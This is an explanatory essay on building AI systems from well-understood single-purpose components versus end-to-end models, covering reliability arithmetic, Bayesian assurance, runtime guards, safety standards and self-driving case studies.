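# Building AI systems from single-purpose components that their builders understand

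## How a task is split and a model chosen for each part

Engineers can build an AI system as one large model that does the whole job, or as several parts that each do one piece of it. Some who build in parts choose the model or program they understand best for each piece, even if it is just a lookup table. They intend to build on that part later and want to know beforehand how it will behave.

A capability is one thing a system must be able to do, such as reading characters or comparing a dose with a limit. A component is a separately built and tested part that supplies one capability. It may be ordinary code or a learned model, whose behaviour comes from training on examples. An interface is the agreed form in which one component passes its result to the next. The main alternative to building a system from components is an end-to-end model, a single model that learns to go from raw input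 to final output, with no intermediate steps fixed by its designers.

### The procedure

The work has five steps, though builders often have to go back and redo an earlier one.

1. List the capabilities the task needs.
2. Fix the interface between each pair of components that exchange anything, including the units and what a component hands over when it has no answer.
3. For each capability, decide how good is good enough. Among the candidates that reach that mark, choose the one the builder understands best.
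4. Test each component alone, on inputs in the form the interface prescribes.
5. Test the whole system, since components that pass alone can still fail together.

Choosing the component is the unusual step. Builders set a minimum accuracy and, among the models that meet it, pick the one they understand best, whereas most model selection takes the model with the highest score. The reason, roughly, is that understanding supports trust in cases that tests don't cover. *Search versus design* gives the example of the US aviation regulator, which approves a new aircraft partly on the manufacturer's description of how each subsystem works.

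The builder must also decide which components to write by hand and which to train. Kence Anderson, who has designed control software for factories and large buildings, offers a rule of thumb in O'Reilly's *Building Blocks for Machine Teaching*. He suggests programming a decision if somebody can state it as a set of rules, and training a model if it depends on many factors and is full of exceptions.

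### An invented example: checking a paper prescription

Suppose a pharmacy wants software that reads paper prescriptions and flags any dose outside the permitted range. One prescription is for "Tessamol 500 mg, three times a day". The drug and its dose limits are invented for this example.

| Capability | Component | What it hands on |
|---|---|---|
| Read the characters | Neural text recogniser | A line of text, or "unreadable" |
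| Identify the drug | Lookup in a list of drug names | A drug code, or "no match" |
| Find the dose and frequency | Small grammar | Milligrams per dose and doses per day, or "no match" |
| Compare with the limits | Arithmetic against a table | "Within limits" or "stop" |

The grammar is a short list of permitted patterns, each made up of a number, then a unit (mg, g or mcg), then a frequency such as "twice a day" or "every 8 hours". It turns the slip into two numbers, 500 (mg per dose) and 3 (doses a day). The last component finds the row for Tessamol, which allows 250 to 1,000 mg per dose and at most 3,000 mg a day. It checks the 500 mg dose and the daily total of 1,500 mg against these limits. Both are within them, so the slip passes.

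Only the recogniser needs training. People write the figure 5 in too many ways for anyone to write rules that cover them all, but examples are easy to collect. The other three components can use rules that already exist. The pharmacy has a list of its drugs, prescribers use a limited set of phrases for doses, and pharmacists have agreed on the limits. These components can therefore be deterministic code, which always gives the same output for the same input, and a pharmacist can check the table of limits line by line.

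This saving depends on the grammar covering enough of the slips. If a prescriber writes "one with breakfast and two at bedtime", which the grammar doesn't cover, a person must deal with the slip. The pharmacy will hardly notice if that happens to one slip in fifty, but if it happens to half of them, the grammar is not good enough, however well its builder understands it.

Suppose the recogniser misreads the dose. If it reads 500 mg as 5,000 mg, the comparison with the table stops the slip, because 5,000 is above 1,000. But if it reads 500 mg as 300 mg, the slip passes, because 300 mg is a permitted dose and 900 mg is a permitted daily total. The patient would get three-fifths of what the doctor ordered, even though the last three components all worked as their builder intended.

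Because the limit check is so simple, its builder can predict that it will miss any misreading that produces another permitted dose. If Tessamol tablets come only in 250 and 500 mg, a further check against tablet strengths would catch the misread 300. It would not catch a 500 misread as 250, so the pharmacy depends on the recogniser alone to avoid errors of that sort.

*Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies* (Pais, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes MEDIC, a real system with a similar structure that Amazon Pharmacy has tested. MEDIC turns prescribers' typed directions into standard wording for patients. First, hand-written rules tidy the text. Then a small language model, trained on 1,000 expert-labelled directions and synthetic variants of them, picks out the dose, the frequency and the other elements. Finally, code assembles the sentence,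 but stops if, for example, the frequency is missing or an element conflicts with the drug database. MEDIC uses a learned model where the invented checker uses a grammar, because prescribers' free text is much less regular than the slips imagined above.

The team compared MEDIC with a model trained on 1.5 million examples to turn the prescriber's text directly into the finished direction. On 1,200 prescriptions, the direct model's suggestions would have caused 1.51 times as many near-misses as MEDIC's, meaning errors that staff catch before they reach the patient. But on the roughly 80% of prescriptions where MEDIC's checks let it answer, the direct model would have caused 0.58 times as many. MEDIC's overall lead therefore came from the cases where it stopped and left a technician to type the direction unaided. In live use, near-misses fell by 33%. Pais and colleagues give the comparison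 only as ratios, for confidentiality, so outsiders cannot tell how often either system makes errors.

### How errors add up along a chain

In the prescription checker each verdict depends on all four components. Leaving aside the odd case where two errors cancel, the verdict is right only if every component is right. For independent components, meaning that a failure in one makes a failure in another neither more nor less likely, the chance of that is the product of the separate chances:

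R = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

A chain of four components, each right 99% of the time, is right about 96% of the time (0.99⁴). A chain of ten is right about 90% of the time. To get 99% from a chain of four, the builder needs about 99.75% from each component. In a reliability handbook, NAVSEA, the US Navy's command for ship systems, traces this multiplication rule to the German V-1 missile team of the Second World War. Engineers call it Lusser's law, after Robert Lusser, a pioneer of reliability engineering.

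Because failures are this rare, the assumption that the components fail independently has little effect on the estimate. The chain is right 99% of the time if all four components always fail together, and 96% of the time if no two ever fail on the same slip. No pattern of overlap can give a figure below 96%, but the figure will be lower if a component is less accurate than assumed. A drug-name lookup that scores 99% on cleanly typed names may do far worse on the recogniser's output, which sometimes has an l in place of a t, so its builder has to test it on that kind of text.

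The product also counts all errors equally. If the recogniser reads 500 as 5,000, the limit check sends the slip to a pharmacist, but if it reads 500 as 300, the result is a wrong dose. Each misreading counts as one failure of the recogniser. The limit check is a guard, a simpler component that checks or blocks the output of a less trusted one while the system runs. The formula leaves out the benefit of a guard and counts it only as another component that can fail.

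### What makes a component transparent

People who favour well-understood components often call them transparent, though transparency is different from understanding. A component is transparent if its workings are open to inspection, and a person understands it if they can say why it does what it does and predict what it will do on new inputs.

The computer scientist Zachary Lipton distinguished three meanings of transparency in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), and researchers still use them. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), for example, classifies its candidate models by these meanings.

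Lipton's strictest meaning is simulatability, which requires that a person can take the input and the model and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. The limit check qualifies because anyone can do it with a pencil. Lipton adds that a model can be large even when a single calculation is short. A table of 10,000 drugs is too long for anyone to hold in mind, but any one slip uses only one row. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* keeps decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of simple questions, simulatable by capping the number of questions in a row.

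Decomposability means that each input, parameter and calculation has its own meaning that people can put into words. A step in a decision tree, for example, might pick out patients whose blood pressure is above a certain value. Lipton warns against accepting such meanings without question. In a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, the weight on vaccination when predicting flu risk can be positive or negative, depending on whether the inputs also include old age and weak immunity.

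Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure, not the finished model. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model will settle on a single solution, but Lipton noted that nobody could guarantee this for deep neural networks. A model may pass this test and fail other tests of transparency. For example, the training of a linear model with a million inputs is well understood, but nobody could run the trained model by hand.

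An interpretable model is simple or constrained enough for a person to follow its actual calculation. That depends on the model's size as much as its type, so a whole family of models can't be called interpretable. Lipton argued that a very long rule list or a very deep tree could be less transparent than a compact neural network.

A component can be transparent without anyone understanding it. In the O'Reilly chapter, Anderson prints a few lines of code that choose between a day controller and a night controller for a building's cooling. The code picks the day controller when the hour is at least 9 and at most 5. No number satisfies both conditions, so the code as printed would always run the night controller. Anderson plainly meant nine in the morning to five in the afternoon. The error got into print even though the code is very easy to inspect. Still, a reader who works through the code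 by hand for two or three times of day will find the error, and nobody could find a comparable one by reading the weights of a neural network.

Susan Gregurick of the National Institutes of Health and Ben Cushing of the software company Red Hat have argued for breaking large generative models into small agents, according to MeriTalk, a news outlet for US government technology. Each agent would have a version number, and logs would record what the agents pass to one another. Such logs help an auditor reproduce a result and locate an error, but they do not explain how any of the agents works.

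### Where the idea comes from

The argument for separable parts is much older than today's learned models. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon (1962) illustrated it with a parable about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have 1,000 parts each. Whenever the telephone rings, the watchmaker has to stop, and any unfinished assembly falls apart. Tempus builds each watch in one go. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger one, and makes a watch from ten of the larger ones. Simon calculated that if the chance of an interruption is 1% for each part added, Tempus takes about four thousand times as long per watch as Hora.

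The figure is wrong by a factor of two. Saltzer (1996), in *Suggestions for classroom discussion of* Simon's paper, notes for a course at MIT, gives the correct working. With a chance p of interruption at each step, the expected number of steps to complete an assembly of k parts is

S = ((1 − p)⁻ᵏ − 1) / p

For Tempus, with k = 1,000, that comes to about 2.3 million steps. Hora has to complete 111 assemblies of ten, at about 10.6 steps each, for a total of 1,174. Tempus therefore needs 1,973 times as many steps as Hora. Simon had told his readers not to take his number seriously, and either figure supports the lesson that stable work does not have to be redone. Tested components give a software builder the same advantage, because when the system fails, the builder can repair one part and keep the others.

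The parable doesn't show where to divide a system. Simon suggested looking for what he called nearly decomposable systems, whose parts interact strongly within themselves and only weakly with one another. He pictured a building with well-insulated walls between the rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles inside each room. The temperature evens out within each room after a few hours, but across the whole building only after days. An observer can therefore study one room over a short period and ignore the rest, and needs only one thermometer per room to study the building over a long period. Simon still wrote that in a complex system, inferring the properties of the whole from the parts and the laws of their interaction is "not a trivial matter".

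Software engineers adopted a different criterion, which David Parnas proposed in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1972). He divided a small indexing program into modules in two ways. One version had a module for each processing step, as a flowchart would suggest. In the other, each module hid one design decision from the rest. Parnas then compared the effects of likely design changes. Changing how the program stored lines of text meant changing every module in the flowchart version, but only one in the other. He also judged that a reader could understand the flowchart version only as a whole, though he called that judgement subjective.

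By this standard the prescription checker looks suspect, because its components follow the order of processing, the method Parnas warned against. The pharmacy can buy a new recogniser without changing anything else, as long as the new one still outputs a line of text. But if the permitted dose comes to depend on the patient's weight, the builder must change the grammar to extract the weight, change the interface to pass it on, and add entries to the table. A builder who expected that change would have divided the task differently.

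### A walking robot

Anderson's main example in the O'Reilly chapter is Cassie, a two-legged robot that a group at the University of California, Berkeley, taught to walk. He describes its controller as four skills, each using the technique that suits it. A library supplies gaits, or repeating patterns of steps. He describes this library as an expert system that stores knowledge of how to walk. A learned policy, which is a neural network that chooses actions, selects and executes a gait. A filter smooths the commands, and simple feedback formulas drive the joints.

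The engineers' own paper, *Reinforcement Learning for Robust Parameterized Locomotion Control of Bipedal Robots* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2021), differs on some points. An optimisation program, not a person, computed the library's 1,331 gaits, one for every combination of 11 forward speeds, 11 sideways speeds and 11 walking heights. The operator's command, not the policy, determines the reference gait. The policy uses that gait and recent joint readings to set target positions for ten motors 30 times a second. The feedback formulas turn these targets into forces 2,000 times a second.

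Most of the components are ordinary mathematics, but the learned one does the hard part, and it isn't limited to the gaits in the library. During training, the team commanded forward speeds up to twice the library's maximum, as well as turns, which none of the stored gaits covers. An engineer who knew all 1,331 gaits could still be unable to predict how Cassie would respond to these commands. Li and colleagues call the policy "end-to-end", the approach Anderson contrasts with his modular designs.

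Anderson also built his own walking robot in simulation. Programs that learned from reward alone had shuffled forward instead of walking, for example by kneeling on one leg and pawing with the other. He divided the task into lifting a leg, planting it and swinging the opposite one, restricted the joint movements allowed in each phase, and gave each phase its own goal. The simulated robot then learned to walk. But all three skills were still neural networks, so an observer could tell which skill was active without knowing how it worked. A builder can therefore split a task into parts without understanding how each part works.

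Engineers disagree about the value of building systems from components they understand. Supporters hold that a builder who knows why each part works can justify more confidence in the system than testing alone would allow. Advocates of end-to-end training hold that a single model that learns its own intermediate steps will do the task better than a chain whose steps people chose. Many safety engineers hold that accidents often come from interactions between parts that each work as intended, so safety is a property of the whole system and cannot be established by examining each part alone.

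## The case for components the builder understands

A builder who needs a component to be right 99 times in 100 can check this by testing it on a few thousand examples, and hardly needs to know how it works inside. Understanding starts to matter when failures must be so rare that nobody can run enough tests to see one.

Bloomfield and Rushby make this argument in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024, revised 2025). Robin Bloomfield, of City St George's, University of London, and John Rushby, of the research institute SRI International, both specialise in safety-critical software. The report is about assurance, which means using evidence and argument to justify a claim that a system will fail no more often than a stated rate.

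### Why testing runs out

Suppose a system has run for n hours without failing and nobody knows anything else about it. Bloomfield and Rushby put the chance that it will run for another n hours without failing at about 50–50. One way to get this figure is to imagine an assessor who begins by treating every failure probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After n successes in a row, that assessor should put the chance of m more at

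(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

When m equals n, this is very close to a half.

Even odds are not good enough when the target is strict. US rules for airliners require any failure that would prevent safe flight and landing to be so unlikely that none is expected in the operating life of all aircraft of that type. Together, the aircraft of a modern type make between 100 million and a billion flights of about 90 minutes each, so the rule allows roughly one failure in a billion hours. Showing this by testing alone would take a billion hours, or about 115,000 years. Testing 1,000 copies at once would still take more than a century. Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion in the 1990s in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*.

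Cars pose a similar problem. Average US drivers cause about one death per 100 million miles. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) cites a calculation that a company would have to drive a self-driving car 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it is no worse. Bloomfield and Rushby suspect that the public will want self-driving cars to be 100 or even 1,000 times safer than human drivers.

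Testing can show that a system meets a modest target, such as one failure in a thousand demands (occasions when the system has to act). But Bloomfield and Rushby warn that even this is hard to do properly, because testers must draw their cases at random from the conditions of real use, reproduce those conditions accurately, and have a reliable way to tell a pass from a failure.

### What knowledge of the design adds

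Engineers certify airliners successfully, as the safety record shows, because they examine how the software was designed and built as well as testing it. This examination gives them confidence that the software contains few faults or none. A fault is a defect in the design, and a failure is the misbehaviour that a fault eventually causes. A component can run for years before a fault makes it fail, but its design will never cause a failure if it has no faults.

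Let c be the probability, judged before any testing, that a component has no fault. If it does have one, let q be its probability of failing on each demand. After n successes, the chance of m more is

R = [c + (1 − c)(1 − q)ⁿ⁺ᵐ] / [c + (1 − c)(1 − q)ⁿ]

The denominator is the chance of passing the n tests. A fault-free component always passes them, and a faulty one passes with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. The numerator is the chance of passing the tests and then handling the m further demands.

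Nobody knows q, so the assessor uses whichever value makes R smallest. This is an example of conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor specifies only the prior beliefs they can defend and assumes the worst about the rest. Ordinary Bayesian inference requires a full set of prior beliefs, which is then revised in light of new evidence. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) gives a general solution, and the formula above is a simple case of it.

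Take c = 0.95 and m = 10n. A large q does little harm to R, because the tests would almost certainly have exposed the fault. A tiny q does little harm either, because the fault would hardly ever show itself in the next 10n demands. The worst value lies in between, at about 0.24/n, which means one failure in roughly 4n demands. A fault of that kind gets through the n tests 78% of the time, but gets through the next 10n demands only 9% of the time. With this q,

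R = (0.95 + 0.05 × 0.069) / (0.95 + 0.05 × 0.784) ≈ 0.96

This calculation is the report's own. Bloomfield and Rushby write only that an assessor who is 95% confident that a system has no faults, and who then sees n hours without failure, can conclude that another 10n hours without failure are likely. The worst case of 96% supports their tenfold multiplier. It also fits a table by Bishop and colleagues, in which a 95% chance of surviving another 10n demands requires a c of about 0.93.

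The same method gives the figures below. The last two columns assume the worst q.

| Further operation, after n demands without failure | Every failure probability equally likely at the start | 50% sure of no fault | 95% sure of no fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| n | 50% | 83% | 98.7% |
| 10n | 9% | 60% | 96.4% |
| 100n | 1% | 52% | 95.3% |

An assessor who knows nothing about the design becomes much less confident as the claim extends further into the future. The other assessors' confidence never falls below c, their probability that the component has no faults, because a component without faults keeps working however long it runs.

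The last column also shows how little the tests contribute. As Bishop and colleagues put it, the method "does not create evidence out of thin air". The tests raise the chance of surviving another 10n demands from a minimum of 95% to 96.4%, so nearly all the confidence existed before testing began.

The argument is therefore only as reliable as the value of c. Assessors base it on how carefully a team worked, how thoroughly it verified the code and how well it can explain the design. Bishop and colleagues treat how much confidence this evidence deserves as a separate problem. They point out that expensively developed and verified systems have gone into operation with serious faults. Early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and the first version of the Ariane 5 rocket's control system was certain to destroy the rocket. Builders can also mistakenly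 believe that they understand a component.

A single failure proves that the component has a fault. Since the assessor has claimed to know nothing about q, the worst-case R then drops to zero, however many successes came before. Salako and Muhammad defend this seemingly harsh result on the grounds that the assessor's stated beliefs don't rule out a component that nearly always fails. To get a useful figure after a failure, the assessor needs grounds for a further belief, for example that the component fails less than once in 10,000 demands even if it is faulty.

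The formula also assumes that test outcomes are independent of one another. Salako and Zhao (2022) examined this assumption for a nuclear plant's protection system in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* and found that it can make an assessment extremely optimistic. Software can be very likely to pass a long series of tests and still have an unacceptably high failure probability, for instance if the tests resemble one another. Dependence between tests weakens what they add to c, but doesn't weaken c itself.

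### Extending the claim year by year

Even with a tenfold multiplier, confidence for a billion hours would take an impractical 100 million hours of testing. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that nobody needs the whole billion at once. In the first year only a few aircraft of a new type are flying, so confidence for about 100,000 hours may be enough. That takes 10,000 hours of testing, just over a year on one machine or six weeks on ten. If the first year passes without a failure, that experience supports a claim about the second year, when more aircraft are flying, and so on, in a process they call bootstrapping.

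Going from 10,000 hours to a billion takes five tenfold steps. The risk at every step comes from the same doubt, whether the software has a fault, so the total risk can't exceed 5%. If each step carried its own separate 4% risk, the total would be nearly 20%.

Bishop and colleagues worked out how far ahead such a claim reaches while a fleet is growing. The multiplier applies to hours of operation, and a growing fleet uses those up faster each year. If vehicles enter service at a constant rate, a multiplier of k in operating hours becomes

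√(k + 1) − 1

in calendar time. A tenfold multiplier therefore becomes 2.3, so after one year without failure the claim covers the next 2.3 years, not the next ten. That is still enough for yearly steps. A sudden rise in production shortens the period. In an example with k = 5, opening a second factory after five years cuts it from 7.2 years to 5.8, and a cautious manufacturer might expand in stages instead.

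Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in the safety of self-driving cars, objects to bootstrapping because the public bears the risk while the company gathers its evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby say he rejects it when it rests on tests and experience alone but accepts it when there is justified confidence beforehand. They concede that early adopters run a greater risk than later ones, but reply that the risk is tolerable from the start and that experience then lowers the estimated risk further.

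In the abstract of a talk, *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022), Koopman lists arguments that a system is "probably perfect" among those that expose road users to undue risk. He concludes in his slides, *Test-centric safety assurance* (2022), that bootstrapping schemes "won't work the way you hope they will". He suggests bootstrapping on the safety case, the documented argument that the vehicle is safe, instead of on miles driven.

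Bloomfield and Rushby also want a documented argument, so the two sides may be closer than the slides suggest. The remaining dispute is whether anyone can honestly claim a high c for a self-driving car. Bishop and colleagues do not expect substantial confidence that a mass-market self-driving car is free of faults. Koopman's argument seems stronger for these vehicles, especially because pedestrians and other drivers never chose to be early adopters. His objection is weaker for a small piece of conventional code that engineers have checked line by line.

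### How doubts add up over several components

So far c has referred to a single component or a whole system. In a system of several components, there is separate doubt about each one. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), which sets out the method Bloomfield and Rushby use to structure a safety argument, has assessors list their doubts about a claim and add up the significance of those doubts.

If a builder thinks each of a system's four components has a 5% chance of containing a fault, the chance that at least one does is at most 20%, however the faults are related. If they are independent, the chance is 18.5%. If the same mistake would affect all four components, it could be as low as 5%. These figures are the chance that a fault exists, whereas the product rule for chains concerns how often components give wrong answers.

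A 20% doubt reduces c to 0.80, which lowers the worst-case chance of surviving another 10n demands from 96% to 85% in the formula above. To keep the total doubt at 5%, the builder must reduce the doubt about each component to 1.25%. With twenty components at 5% each, the total reaches 100% and the method gives no assurance.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* describes this way of adding doubts as relatively pessimistic and best suited to small arguments whose parts all deserve high confidence.

 
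The 2025 paper recommends it where a rough, conservative estimate will do, which fits a system made of a few simple components.

Splitting one component's task among four reduces the total doubt only if the average doubt about each new component is less than a quarter of the doubt about the original. Supporters expect this because a person can check a small component with one capability far more completely than a large one with many. The total also includes doubt about how the components fit together.

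### Hazards, partitions and unrequired behaviour

Separate components also make it easier to identify hazards, which are circumstances with an unacceptably high risk of leading to harm. In a common method called HAZOP, analysts ask what would happen if each of a system's outputs were late, wrong or absent.

One of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples is an unmanned aircraft that must stay inside a permitted block of airspace. If the navigation system reports the position late, the aircraft may cross the boundary before anything can turn it back. If the position is wrong, the aircraft may leave the block while appearing to be inside it. Designers must also decide beforehand what the aircraft does if it receives no position. Analysts can examine these failures because the navigation system passes the position to other components through an interface. An end-to-end model may output only the final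 command, with no separate position for analysts to examine.

A list of hazards is never complete. Bloomfield and Rushby call hazard analysis an inexact science that depends on skill and experience, and each remedy can bring new hazards. For example, a fire suppression system reduces the danger of fire, but the designers must consider how it might fail. For AI components, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest asking further questions, such as what happens if an output is a lie, or is biased or offensive.

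Engineers also try to use partitioning, which means separating the parts that prevent harm from the parts that do the system's everyday work, and protecting the first group from the second. This keeps the parts that need the most assurance small and simple, which matters because complexity both causes faults and hides them. The builder can then spend most of the checking effort on, say, a few hundred lines of code instead of a few hundred thousand. The barriers between the parts have to hold, though, and Bloomfield and Rushby count the mechanisms that enforce them among the hardest engineering problems in computer science, so they advise builders to use only well-tested mechanisms.

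According to Bloomfield and Rushby, once engineers have settled what a system must do, they have to verify that the detailed specification meets the requirements, that the finished software meets the specification, and that anything in the software that nobody required does no unacceptable harm. They call the third property innocuity. For example, if a program needs only a few trigonometric functions but its builder installs a whole mathematical library, somebody has to show that the rest of the library is harmless.

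Showing that a component is safe is easier when it has only one capability. A lookup table does almost nothing beyond its purpose, but a general-purpose language model doing the same lookup can also write poems, give medical advice and follow instructions hidden in its input. Its builder would have to show that none of these abilities can cause harm.

### Why learned components get guards instead

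In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) do not believe that anyone can understand machine-learned components well enough to assure them. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the model does well on its examples. Its builders hope it will also do well on similar inputs but have no strong method to guarantee this. Researchers have linked some groups of artificial neurons to recognisable concepts, which Bloomfield and Rushby regard as progress but still some way short of what assurance requires. They conclude that engineers can assure traditional software because they know exactly how it works, but must treat AI components as untrusted black boxes.

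Being able to read the model would solve only part of the problem. A component has a fault if it departs from what it should do, so c is meaningful only if somebody can state what the component should do. According to the US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), the specification of a learned component is its set of training examples, and no set can cover every possible input. The report finds that current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards, partly because training favours common cases over rare ones.

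This limits how far the argument supports choosing the best-understood model. The argument fully supports deterministic code with a written specification, such as the limit check in the prescription example, but it gives much less support to a simple learned model. The builder of a short learned rule list can predict its answer on any input, but if the list is right only 97% of the time, the builder already knows that it will fail, and c is zero. Choosing the list over a neural network with the same accuracy doesn't raise c. Readable rules can also be unsound. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that in the expert systems of the 1980s, rules that were reasonable individually could be inconsistent or incomplete together.

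A simple learned model can still be the better choice, because its builder may be able to foresee where it will go wrong and add a check there. But this does not justify 95% confidence that the model has no faults.

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend guards for learned components. In the aircraft example, AI may fly the aircraft, but a conventional navigation system checks the aircraft's position, and a conventional guidance system takes over if the aircraft is about to leave the permitted airspace. Engineers can assure both conventional systems without knowing how the AI works or showing that it will fly well, because they only have to show that the guard will keep the aircraft inside that airspace.

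Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, analysed a similar pairing of a complex channel, which presumably has faults, with one so simple and thoroughly analysed that it may have none. Suppose the complex channel fails once in 1,000 demands, and there is a 5% chance that the simple one has a fault. If either channel can keep the system safe, the system fails only when the complex channel fails and the simple one has a fault. Whether the simple channel has a fault was settled before the demand arrived, so the two probabilities can be multiplied, giving at most 1 failure in 20,000 demands. Multiplying the failure rates of two faulty channels is much less reliable, because a demand that is hard for one is often hard for the other.

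Many guards can't be this simple. A guard that stops a car from hitting a pedestrian needs the pedestrian's location, and finding it usually takes machine learning. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across a road in Arizona. Its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the system kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or other, and never established where she was heading. A guard that relied on the same system's output would have made the same error.

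The alternative is a cruder guard, such as automatic emergency braking. In tests by the American Automobile Association, current braking systems were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but did nothing to prevent sideways collisions at junctions. A crude guard may also brake unnecessarily. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest an arrangement used in nuclear power, where an intermediate system is meant to bring the plant back within safe limits before the shutdown system has to act. The intermediate system need not be perfect, because it is there to make emergency shutdowns rare. A car could likewise have a second AI system devoted to safety, with assured emergency braking as a backup.

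Engineers cannot assess a guard entirely by itself either. Bishop and colleagues point out that nobody can estimate how much a safety monitor helps without considering the vehicle it monitors. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied logs that record a monitor's errors without distinguishing missed dangers from false alarms. They found that even assessors who tried to use such logs cautiously could reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. When a monitor intervenes, it also changes what happens next, so analysts have to reconstruct whether the intervention was necessary.

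### How safety standards treat separate parts

ISO 26262, the main standard for the functional safety of production cars, requires evidence about individual software components as well as the whole vehicle. Manufacturers must specify the software's safety requirements, verify each unit, and then verify the units together. They rate each hazardous event by how severe it would be, how often the situation arises and how easily a driver could control it. The resulting Automotive Safety Integrity Level determines how rigorous the checking must be and how independent of the developers the checkers must be.

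ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers cases where nothing has broken but the design isn't good enough for the situation, such as when a camera system fails to recognise an unusual object. ISO/PAS 8800 adapts both to AI components. A car maker therefore cannot meet its obligations just by showing that each component follows its specification.

Bishop and colleagues explain that Western regulators certify civil aviation software if it complies with guidelines such as DO-178C, which set out good development practice. The regulators do not ask for a probability that the software is free of design faults. For unmanned aircraft, the industry guideline F3269-17 endorses using conventional, assured components to check complex ones during flight.

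The UK's nuclear regulator comes closest to using the reasoning behind the formula. It asks for evidence that the developers worked to a high standard, which bears on c, and for independent checks that include statistical testing, which supply n. Bishop and colleagues add that the regulator has usually applied this approach to systems that do not individually need extreme reliability, because other layers of protection are in place in case they fail.

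## The case for one model trained end to end

A builder who splits a task into components must decide in advance what each one will pass to the next. In the pharmacy example, the builder decided that the grammar would pass on only the dose and frequency from the slip. Advocates of end-to-end training think people make these decisions badly and should instead train a model on enough data to learn what information to keep. Much of the evidence comes from self-driving cars, where companies have tried both methods on public roads.

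### What a hand-chosen interface throws away

Suppose a car's vision component reports each pedestrian as a box with a position, a size and a speed. Whether a man standing at the kerb glances at the approaching car is a good clue to whether he will step out, but the box has no field for that. The planner, which chooses the car's path, does not receive the image, so it cannot use this clue however well it is built.

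Information theory expresses this as an inequality. Let X be the camera image, Z the boxes computed from it, and Y what the planner needs to know, which here is whether the man steps out. The mutual information I(Y;X) measures, in bits, how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. If Z is computed from X alone, then

I(Y;Z) ≤ I(Y;X)

In words, processing the image can't add to what it reveals about the man's next step, and may remove some of it.

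In an imaginary group of 100 pedestrians with identical boxes, 50 are looking at the car. Two of them step into the road, as do 18 of the 50 who aren't looking. A planner that receives only the boxes must give everyone a 20% chance of stepping out. A planner that also receives whether each person is looking can give 4% to those who are and 36% to those who aren't, and slow down for the second group. Whether a person is looking provides about 0.13 bits of information about whether they will step out, and the boxes provide none.

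Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI team, makes the same argument in *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026). He showed one car waiting for a line of chickens and a straggler to cross, and another backing up to drive around geese that were standing still. The birds' legs showed their intentions, but he thought building a chicken-leg detector to report them would be far too complicated. He calls hand-chosen interfaces "leaky abstractions", partly because they don't pass on how uncertain the measurements are.

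A builder could add fields for a pedestrian's glances and legs, but Waymo's co-CEO Dmitri Dolgov doubts that any list of variables would be enough for good driving. He said this to Understanding AI, the newsletter that published *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. A newer method still divides the scene into objects, but training determines what the system records about each one. The system stores this information in a vector, a list of numbers whose meanings nobody sets beforehand. A pedestrian's vector might include the position of the head, arms and legs.

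The inequality doesn't determine how much information an interface loses, and the loss is zero if Z keeps everything relevant to Y. It also applies to every layer of an end-to-end model, which has to discard nearly all of its input too. Elluswamy estimates that 30 seconds of input to a Tesla comes to about two billion tokens, or units of data, which the network must reduce to two numbers, for steering and acceleration. He considers this one of the main difficulties of his approach, because a network with so much input can easily learn a coincidence, such as something that happened to be in view whenever drivers braked.

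Discarding information can therefore help when examples are limited. Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance systems, uses this argument. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz (2024), in *Autonomous decisions*, describe the choice as a trade-off between bias, the error of a system too simple to reflect reality, and variance, the error of one that fits its training data too closely and fails on new cases. Mobileye's *Compound AI* (2025) defends hand-set abstractions by arguing that they reduce variance.

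### Training every part for the final task

Even if an interface passes on everything the planner needs, the system may still do badly because each component was trained for its own score. A detector scored on the share of objects it finds gets as much credit for finding a parked car behind the vehicle as for finding a cyclist ahead, though only the cyclist affects what the vehicle should do next. Teams also tend to train later components on cleaner inputs than those components will get in use. Most datasets for forecasting how road users will move rely on boxes that people have drawn around them, and Hu and colleagues point out that a car on the road has no such boxes.

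Joint training replaces the separate scores with a shared one. The model outputs a path, and the training program compares it with the path a human driver took. The program then works backwards through every component, adjusting each in the direction that would have improved the path. This requires components to exchange numbers that vary smoothly. A hard choice between "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian" blocks the correction, which is one reason the components of jointly trained systems exchange learned vectors.

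Hu, Yang and colleagues (2023) introduced UniAD, an influential early example, in *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving*. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of the field, calls it a conceptual turning point. UniAD combines images from several cameras into a view of the scene from above. One component tracks road users and another marks lanes and crossings. Two others predict where each road user will go and which patches of ground will be occupied. A planner then chooses the car's path for the next three seconds.

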